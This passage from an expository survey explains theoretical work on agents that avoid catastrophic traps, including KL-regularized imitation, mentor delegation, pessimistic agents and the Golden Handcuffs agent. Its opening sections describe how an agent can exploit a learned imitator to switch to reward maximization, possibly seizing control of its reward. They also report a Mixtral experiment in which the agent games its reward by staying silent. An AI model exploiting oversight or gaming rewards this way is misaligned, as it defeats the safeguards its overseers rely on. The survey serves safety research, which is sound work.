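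*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this exclusion can fail too, because the base policy is only a learned imitation of the people the designer trusts. Suppose those people never delete a certain file, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.5%. An agent that deletes the file 0.5% of the time matches the imitator and incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people's own policy is infinite.

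Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction to predict what the trusted people would do. It has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the people's behavior so far, and any simple event that has never happened. A second hypothesis is that the people behave in the same way until the event occurs and then do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second hypothesis needs only a little extra code, to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. If this takes 20 bits, its weight is about a millionth of the first one's.
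3. More data can't change that ratio before the event occurs, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then.
4. Once the event occurs, the agent can start maximizing reward. It pays at most about 14 nats for this over its whole life, because its own behavior then leads the imitator to expect more of the same.

This is the same problem as with "safe" and "saferous", except that here the agent has an incentive to find the unwanted rule. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the designer can hardly ever safely loosen the limit. This is dangerous if, as they assume, nearly maximal reward requires harmful behavior, such as seizing control of the reward.

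Another experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and received a higher reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were. It was penalized for diverging from Mixtral itself, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the penalty came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the original model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

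Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a silent teacher. If so, the 10-nat agent was further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple pattern unlike human behavior while diverging little from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether policies that seize control of the reward are simple enough for this.

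### An imitator that assumes the least

The proposed remedy is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted people that is still plausible enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives left, right and stop probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0%, and another gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses 50%, 30% and 0%. These add up to 80%, so it asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

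As long as the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates do. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of those people, and never takes an action they would take with zero probability. But if they have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the agent can raise that chance as before.

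To keep the correct hypothesis with probability 1 − δ, the designer must set the plausibility threshold below δ times that hypothesis's prior weight, which the designer doesn't know. For a 100-bit hypothesis and δ = 1%, the threshold must be below 10⁻³². A threshold this low makes the imitator keep many more hypotheses, so it asks for help more often.

No computer can run this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a starting point, but are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophes are possible, since every model in it might miss the same possibility. Their agent also needs people available to answer its requests for help, although these become rarer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, regard some outside guidance as unavoidable in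 fully general environments.

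## The view that an agent should ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent can't safely find out which door leads to Hell by opening one, but someone who already knows can show it the right door. Several theorists have built guarantees on this idea. They give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it or show it one, and the agent must decide when to ask.

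People often already know what an agent would need to know to avoid traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that for any task a person can do, someone has the necessary knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the agent. A designer could try to write it down as a formal specification, but much of what a surgeon knows, for example, is intuitive. A surgeon who can't state every rule can still operate while the agent watches.

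A mentor could also let the agent propose actions and veto the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues think this works well if the mentor recognizes every danger, but they doubt that a mentor always will in a complex environment. A plant operator might approve twenty valve changes one at a time that together cause an explosion. The operator is unlikely to make those changes unprompted, so an agent that relies on demonstrations would not learn them.

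An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it saves the mentor no work. Theorists therefore also require the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's model develops a setting that Clouse described in 1997. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. If it delegates, the advisor acts in its place, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

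The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, which rules out entering traps. There must also be some action, optimal in the long run, that it takes with probability above a fixed number ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor "ε-sane". An ε-sane advisor may still perform badly, because even one that acts at random can qualify where there are no traps.

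The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
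3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

As long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis, every action that passes the check is one the real advisor would sometimes take. The advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either.

Suppose there are three buttons. One leads to a trap, one does nothing, and one earns a point and leaves the agent where it is. The advisor avoids the trap and presses each of the other two half the time. The agent starts out considering all six arrangements possible, so any button might be the trap, and it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor's button earns a point, the agent can press that button from then on. If the button does nothing, the agent still can't tell the other two apart, so it delegates again. The agent needs two delegations on average, and afterwards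 it earns a point at every step, while the advisor alone would average half a point per step.

The agent can therefore do better than its advisor, and in this respect the guarantee is stronger than a promise to match a baseline. Delegations also become rare, because the agent uses each one to test its hypotheses. If the advisor takes the action in question, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it. If the advisor keeps avoiding the action, the agent loses confidence in the hypotheses that recommended it.

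Kosoy proves that regret vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to it. With values scaled so that the maximum is 1, the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps loses at most about 1% of the maximum value and delegates about 100 times.

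The designer has to build a different agent for each horizon, with longer intervals and a lower threshold as the horizon grows. Any one of these agents may discard the true hypothesis by chance and then enter a trap. Like subconstant regret, the probability of this goes to zero only across the series of agents, as the planned running time grows.

The regret bound has large constants and grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the advisor picks a best action 10% of the time, and each non-fatal error loses about nine points. Even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 3 trillion steps.

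### How much the advisor must know

An earlier version of Kosoy's result placed a stronger condition on the advisor, which had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) dropped that requirement, but its agent sees the rewards itself, which the earlier agent did not. The regret bound over n steps rose from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 215,000 points to a million over 100 million steps.

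Kosoy also extended the theorem to "corrupt" states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The extension assumes that the advisor never leads the agent from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one, and that there is a nearly optimal way to stay out of corrupt states. Kosoy concedes that this is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it requires an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. According to MIRI, Kosoy has a further variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that its advisor could not prevent alone.

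One of the proofs assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting state. This excludes only states that the agent could never enter, so it still allows traps, such as a pit that the agent can fall into but not get out of. The assumption therefore doesn't limit the result to ergodic environments, although Michael Cohen objected in a comment on Kosoy's post that it seems to.

A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

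### Deferring when there is much to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for the class of all computable environments. It is the agent that did better than the three explorers in their grid experiment. Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and the second must include the mentor's real policy. When it acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor.

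To decide whether to defer, Mentee calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for m steps, for every m from 1 up. It measures learning by how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would move. It multiplies each expected gain by η/m, where η is a constant the designer sets, and caps the result at 1. The probability of deferring is a weighted average of these numbers, with weight 1/(m(m + 1)) for m steps, so a single step gets half the total weight and longer stretches get less.

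Long stretches need some weight because Mentee can learn some facts only after the mentor takes several actions in a row, such as fetching a key and then opening a cupboard with it. The calculation for length m also includes stretches that would have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, because otherwise Mentee might let the mentor fetch the key but take back control before the cupboard is opened.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero with probability 1 because, as with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, if the agent's horizon doesn't keep growing, the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's. They give no rate for either result.

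The second theorem compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current situation, so it still holds if Mentee has driven into a pit, as asymptotic optimality does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it may still judge a trap worth the risk, as any Bayesian agent may.

In the experiment, the mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Cells with rewards were at least five moves from the start and gave 1 point with probability 0.75. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and deferred to it on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. So an agent can learn from a safe but aimless mentor and surpass it. The experiment did not test mentors who are unsure where the traps are.

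### Transferring an answer to similar situations

Neither Kosoy's agent nor Mentee uses a measure of similarity between situations. Kosoy's agent faces a finite number of states, and Mentee relies on its prior. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use no prior over environments, and they allow infinitely many situations because a real agent hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice.

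At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor. As before, the payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. It never observes a payoff, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent needs some way to apply those answers to new inputs. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. The assumption of local generalization is that, for any two inputs x and x′,

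|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. So if the agent copies what the mentor did on a similar input, it adds little risk, and the limit on the added risk grows with the distance.

For example, a mentor may have shown that a doctor can ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.05 per millimeter, ignoring an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot adds at most half a percentage point of risk. If the danger does jump at 3 mm, the assumption fails for this measure of distance, and a suitable measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent only has to calculate how far a new input is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are encoded.

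### Why a perfectly safe mentor is not enough

Local generalization doesn't by itself make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, in the worst case the agent's chance of survival goes to zero, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges, but its risk rises steadily to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the action that is safe throughout can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others, and the agent can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

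The proof depends on choosing the right number of sections. If there are too few, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, each wrong action does so little harm that the total risk stays at about L/8. Plaut and colleagues choose √(Q · T) sections, where Q is the expected number of questions. Most sections then contain no question, and the total risk is about (L/8) · √(T/Q), which grows without limit if Q grows more slowly than T.

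With L = 1, 100 million steps and 10,000 questions, there are a million sections. Each wrong action adds a risk of at most one in two million, and one in four million on average. The agent takes about 50 million wrong actions, so the risks add up to about 12.5 and its chance of survival is about 4 in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two survival chances, so the regret is unbounded. The difference between the chances themselves tends to 1, its maximum.

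Asking on a fixed share of steps doesn't solve the problem either, unless the share is large. Suppose the agent asks on 1% of steps and there are twice as many sections as questions. Half of the sections then contain no question, and the agent is wrong on about a quarter of its steps. Its chance of survival is about 4%, however long the run is.

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with a separate choice in every section. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They use two standard measures of complexity.

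The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions to those inputs. Rules of the form "operate on any spot larger than c millimeters" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as the run gets longer.

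The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best possible learner by choosing each input based on the learner's earlier answers. It can be infinite even for simple classes. For example, when a learner has to find the cutoff c, an opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range, and the learner may be wrong every time.

The positive theorem holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, for instance, an opponent can make some inputs ten times as likely but can't keep choosing one exact point. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an opponent chooses the exact inputs.

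### How the agent decides whether to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Before the run, the agent replaces the class of possible mentor policies, which may be infinite, with a finite list of candidates that approximates it. It gives all candidates the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, even if the input looks familiar. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer and picks one that fits the answer best.
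3. If it hasn't asked, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights. In both cases the candidate it has picked proposes an action.
4. It looks through its stored inputs for those on which the mentor took the proposed action. If none is within a set distance of the present input, the agent asks the mentor (unless it already has), takes the mentor's action, and stores the input with the answer.
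5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how often the agent chooses a different action from the mentor, and the test in step 4 limits how much damage each such mistake can do. The test must use a similar case in which the mentor took the same action. If a candidate proposes to ignore a 3.1 mm spot, a case where the mentor operated on a 3 mm spot doesn't help, because local generalization then limits only the risk of operating.

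Suppose the set distance is 0.001 and L is 1. Each mistake then adds at most 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe, so an agent that makes 20 mistakes in its life adds at most 2%. For longer planned runs, the designer makes the distance smaller, quickly enough that the total added risk goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that the designer can do this while the share of steps on which the agent asks a question also goes to zero.

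The guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 1% of runs, the guarantee is only that the agent's rate approaches 1% or less.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, whose final version appeared in 2026, extends the result to ordinary rewards in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues allow the agent's actions to have irreversible effects and assume that it is never reset. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

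The argument starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action at every step and always finds out afterward whether it was right. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class with Littlestone dimension d, this learner makes at most d mistakes.

**The first reduction removes most of the feedback.** The agent asks the mentor on an average of k randomly chosen steps and learns only from those. The expected number of mistakes grows by at most a factor of T/k. For example, if d = 5 and the agent asks at random on 100,000 of a million steps, it makes at most 50 mistakes on average.

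The test for unfamiliar states then limits the harm from each mistake. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.00001, 50 mistakes add at most 0.0005 to the risk of catastrophe. If the states lie on a line of length 1, the test adds at most about 100,000 questions per action, because nearly all stored states with the same action are farther apart than the set distance. With two actions, the agent asks at most about 300,000 questions in total.

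The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that an agent with a low total risk of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The regret is at most (T + 1) times the bound on total risk, or about 500 points out of a possible million in the example. The factor of about T arises because one step into a trap can lose the agent a point at every later step. So if total risk goes to zero as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T.

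This regret includes the cost of entering a trap, because the agent and the mentor each earn rewards along their own path. To bound it, Plaut and colleagues split it into how much worse the agent's states are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reached.

The state part is harder to bound. The proof assumes local generalization for transitions, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. A change in those probabilities can then be treated as the "catastrophe" of the earlier model. The agent observes neither risks nor rewards, so it behaves the same way whatever they are, and a single run satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions. A designer therefore doesn't have to list the catastrophes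 in advance.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. Kosoy's theorem and an algorithm by Maillard and colleagues (2019) both require finitely many states. The algorithm requests demonstrations of whole sequences of actions, and its regret can be linear when actions are irreversible enough. However, Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum even with a mediocre advisor, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance.

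### How slowly the questions become rare

The final theorem bounds both the regret and the number of questions by order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This omits logarithms and factors for the complexity of the mentor's class, the smoothness of the states and the size of the region they cover. Dividing by T bounds the share of steps on which the agent asks by order T^(−1/(2n+2)).

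The earlier theorem has a different exponent, so its bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows how long a run must be before each bound falls to 1%, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions n | *Avoiding Catastrophe* | *Safe Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹² steps | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10²⁰ steps | 10¹² steps |
| 3 | 10²⁸ steps | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 10⁸⁴ steps | 10⁴⁴ steps |

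At a million steps per second, 10⁸ steps take less than two minutes, while 10⁴⁴ steps would take more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. Ten dimensions is not many, since a 28-by-28 grayscale image has 784 dimensions if each pixel counts as one, although a good encoding might need far fewer.

These are upper bounds, so a different algorithm might ask less often. But the algorithm in the theorem does ask at about this rate, because its random questions alone occur with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) at each familiar step. With n = 10 dimensions and a run of T = 1 billion steps, that is 39% of familiar steps.

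A designer who wants questions on 1% of steps and an average regret of 1% can choose the settings for those targets directly. By the same bounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, meeting them takes about 10⁶ steps in one dimension and 10⁴² in ten. The improvement in ten dimensions hardly matters because an agent that meets states all over the space has to ask about every small region separately, and there are too many regions. An agent whose states stay in a small part of the space would have far fewer regions to ask about.

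Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for infinitely many states when all errors are recoverable, so the slow rate is not specific to environments with traps. With a mentor and local generalization, an agent can thus learn in the presence of traps at the rate already known for environments without them.

Computing power is another obstacle. For a VC dimension of 5, one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the list of candidate policies in *Avoiding Catastrophe* may contain up to about 10²⁸ entries, and the agent has to update their weights during the run. Plaut and colleagues suggest that known techniques could avoid writing out the full list.

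Another suggestion is to give the agent recorded demonstrations before it starts. Human drivers, for example, have already been through many of the situations a self-driving car will meet, so the car wouldn't need to ask about those. The theorems don't yet cover this case, and they also assume that the agent can observe its state completely and measure distances between states without error.

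## Pessimism about new situations as a rule for when to defer

Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a measure of distance to tell whether a situation is familiar. An agent can do without one if it defers whenever disaster is plausible enough under its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent for environments so complex that nobody could list all the bad outcomes in advance.

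### Planning for the worst plausible environment

Like Mentee, the agent has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it ranks the environments by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. A policy's pessimistic value is its expected reward in whichever of these environments is worst for it, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

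This rule discourages exploration, because an untried action usually turns out badly in at least one plausible environment, so the mentor has to do the exploring. The agent draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds its own best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor policy's value is 0.8, the agent's best pessimistic value is 0.3, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 25% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its best pessimistic value is zero.

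Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. The agent doesn't know this and still considers a reward of zero possible. With probability 1, its best pessimistic value is zero only finitely often.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. As with Mentee, they give no rates, and they compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation. The agent can surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

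### The guarantee about unprecedented events

In the safety theorem, an event is any property of the agent's history up to and including its latest action, such as "the robot has just driven down the stairs". The theorem limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event. The mentor can still cause the event first, but if the mentor never does, the event probably never happens.

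The proof reverses the argument about optimal explorers, in which the warehouse robot had to try the stairs in case they led to the maximum reward forever. The pessimistic robot considers a "doomed" environment, which is identical to the real one until the robot drives down the stairs, and then gives zero reward forever. The two environments give the same predictions until then, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their probabilities.

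Misleading observations may lower the real environment's probability, but they are unlikely to lower it much. The chance that its probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the doomed environment probably remains among the plausible ones for the robot's whole lifetime. Driving down the stairs then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the robot does something else, or defers if every alternative also has a pessimistic value of zero.

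Cohen and Hutter choose a class of environments that automatically contains the doomed ones, such as all those that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. The only condition is that a program can check for the event without exceeding those limits. The designer doesn't have to know that the stairs are dangerous, or even that they exist, and unlike in the infra-Bayesian lever experiment, nobody has to add risky worlds by hand.

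The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the doomed environment. Suppose the real environment has a prior probability of one in a million, and the doomed one needs 10 more bits of description, so its prior is about one in a billion. To keep the risk below 1%, the designer has to set 1 − β to about 10⁻¹¹. If a long initial period under the mentor's control raised the probability of the real environment to one half, 1 − β could rise to about 5 in a million.

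These figures weaken the informal case that such an agent would do much better than a person. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent with β = 99% should exploit any pattern that is 99% likely to be real given its observations, and that people miss such patterns very often. But at that β, the proof covers only events that add fewer than about 7 bits, even if the agent is otherwise sure of its environment. To be safe from the 10-bit event in the example, an agent needs a β of about 99.9995%, and it can then rely only on patterns it is about that certain are real.

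### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect more simply. Their agent uses AIXI's prior over all computable environments and doesn't search for the worst one. It works as follows:

1. The designer scales the rewards so that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number.
2. At each step, the agent calculates the highest expected value it could achieve under its current beliefs. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action.
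3. In addition, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest expected value. Ebtekar and Cohen call this its optimizing policy.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will get −L at every step from now on. In the best case, it gets 1 at every step otherwise. Its value is therefore at most

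(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

With L = 999, this is −1 when p is 0.2%, so a 0.2% chance is enough to make the agent defer. An agent whose prior included no reward below 0 would lose only 0.2% of its value at the same probability and would hardly change its behavior.

Such an agent can gain little and lose a great deal from anything new. The designer could get the same result without negative rewards by keeping the prior's range at 0 to 1 and rescaling all true rewards to lie between 0.999 and 1.

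At first the agent has no evidence that rewards of −L are rare. It becomes more confident as it keeps receiving rewards of 0 or more, but it may take longer than any computable function can bound to become confident that *all* future rewards will be non-negative. Discounting solves this problem because the agent then only needs confidence about the near future, which it gains much sooner.

The random mentor episodes let the agent learn strategies it would not have tried. Over time, they become rarer but longer. With γ = 0.9, an episode has a 10% chance of starting at step 1,000 and lasts about 12 steps. At step 1,000,000, the chance is 1% and the length is about 23 steps. These episodes take up at most about 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

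### Description length as a measure of novelty

The agent has no explicit test for novelty, but Ebtekar and Cohen show that its deferrals are related to stopping complexity, a measure that Vovk and Pavlovic introduced.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit number N" requires about log₂ N bits, so about 20 bits for the millionth exit. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is the same length however far away the bridge is. But "take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't yet see the bridge when they have to turn.

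The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one item at a time, and halts at that moment without looking ahead. The first time a robot drives down a staircase has a low stopping complexity, because "halt when the robot first drives down a staircase" is a short instruction. An ordinary trip between two shelves, after thousands of similar ones, usually has a higher one, because the program must specify which trip to halt at.

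Andreev and colleagues define the measure so that every history, however long, contains fewer than 2ⁿ moments with a stopping complexity below n. Even an infinite run therefore has fewer than 1,024 moments below 10 bits. An agent that defers only at such moments will eventually stop deferring.

### The safety theorem

For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, for any history, whether E has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

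L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does.

The proof again uses doomed environments:

1. Take any environment that fits the history so far, and combine its program with the shortest program that recognizes E. The combined environment behaves like the original until E occurs, and gives a reward of −L at every step afterward.
2. The combination needs K(E) bits more than the original, plus a constant, so it has about 2^(−K(E)) times the original's weight, up to a constant factor. Observations can't change this ratio before E occurs.
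3. Every environment the agent considers has a doomed version, so an action that triggers E for the first time brings at least this probability of getting −L forever. If L is large enough, the formula 1 − (L + 1)p puts the value of the action at −1 or less.
4. The optimizing policy acts only if the best available action has a value above −1, and it chooses that action. So it never chooses one that triggers E for the first time.

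Cohen, Hutter and colleagues used almost the same construction to show how an agent can exploit an imitator, but here it makes the agent cautious. This caution resembles the fear that a dogmatic prior creates, except that the designer doesn't have to choose a policy for the agent to follow. An ordinary universal prior already contains the doomed environments, and a large L makes the agent take them seriously.

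This theorem is stronger than the one from 2020 because it has no probability of failure and doesn't depend on how likely the agent thought the real environment was. The earlier proof needs the doomed version of the *real* environment to stay plausible, while the new one uses the doomed versions of all environments, whose combined share of the agent's belief can't fall before E occurs.

The protection weakens each time E occurs, because a program that halts at the nth occurrence of E also has to specify n. If L is 1,000 times the required size, the optimizing policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, but the theorem doesn't rule out the 37th. A mentor who has to cause a harmful event once, perhaps in an emergency, therefore uses up some of the protection. But the agent hands over control immediately after the first occurrence, so a mentor can repair the damage or shut the agent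 down.

### Performance and the cost of a larger L

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. More exactly, the agent's value is at least the best mentor's minus ε on all but about T^(2/3 + ε) of the first T steps. The result holds for every mentor with a large enough chance of being chosen for the random episodes. The proof bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls. The sum of the unsquared shortfalls could grow faster, but at most like T^(5/6), ignoring logarithms, which is still sublinear.

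As in the 2020 result, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so only the safety theorem protects the agent from traps, and it covers only traps that the agent would enter by triggering a simple enough event.

A larger L covers more complicated events but weakens the other guarantees. The table assumes one mentor, a discount factor of 0.9 and a real environment that takes 100 bits to describe. The second column gives the approximate chance of permanent −L at which the agent defers. The last column shows how long a run must be before the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls falls below T, the largest value that sum could take.

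| L | Chance that forces deferral | Largest K(E) + C covered | Upper bound on expected safety deferrals | Steps before the performance bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 in 500 | 10 bits | 710,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 20 bits | 730 million | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 30 bits | 740 billion | 3 × 10⁶¹ |

The number of safety deferrals is finite even for an agent that runs forever, so their share of all steps goes to zero. But each additional bit of K(E) doubles the upper bound on their number. At a billion steps per second, 3 × 10²⁵ steps would take about a billion years. These figures are upper bounds, so the true ones may be much lower.

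Thirty bits is also very little. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, but L would have to exceed 10³⁰¹ to cover an event that takes a program of that length to recognize. Although the theorem covers events that the designer can't describe, the designer can't work out how large L must be to cover them.

### What an approximation would preserve

No computer can run the agent, because AIXI's prior is not computable. Cohen and Hutter restrict the prior to events that a program can recognize quickly, which makes the algorithm computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which may approximate Solomonoff induction, could replace it.

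*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one affects deferral decisions in tasks of fixed length. Let b be an upper limit on how much the two predictors can disagree about the probability of any outcome, under any policy the agent might consider. The learned agent is certain to make the same decision as the ideal one only if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than (L + 1) · b plus an allowance for planning errors.

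A designer can ensure that the learned agent never misses a deferral by raising the threshold by the margin (L + 1) · b. With L = 999 and b = 0.1%, that margin is 1, so the threshold rises from −1 to 0. Because no value can exceed 1, this removes half of the range in which the agent may act. If b is 0.2%, the threshold rises to 1 and the agent always defers.

The approximation is also least reliable in situations that are rare in training, where the agent most needs it. Suwandi shows that the permitted prediction error after a given history is inversely proportional to how often that history comes up in training. For a situation that comes up in one training run in 10,000, the main term in the limit on b is 100 times as large as for a run as a whole. For situations that never come up in training, there is no guarantee.

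A learned agent can be unsafe even if it defers exactly when the ideal agent does. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes action 1. A tiny prediction error leads the learned agent to take action 2. Neither agent defers, but in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails. The theorems about Golden Handcuffs concern the ideal agent, so, as Suwandi notes, this example doesn't contradict them. But a working version needs a separate argument about the actions it takes between deferrals.

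### Harmless novelty, superhuman results and successors

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. With a large enough L, it needs a mentor the first time it presses a green button or greets someone in Portuguese. It would even defer at its millionth step, when nothing unusual is happening, because "halt at step one million" is a short program.

The agent also can't be the first to achieve a simply described result that is beyond its mentors. For example, a fairly short program can check whether a text is a valid proof of a particular mathematical conjecture. If no mentor can find a proof, a sufficiently large L prevents the agent from ever writing one. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that they are safe. The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from causing new events that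 only a long program can recognize, and some of those may be catastrophes.

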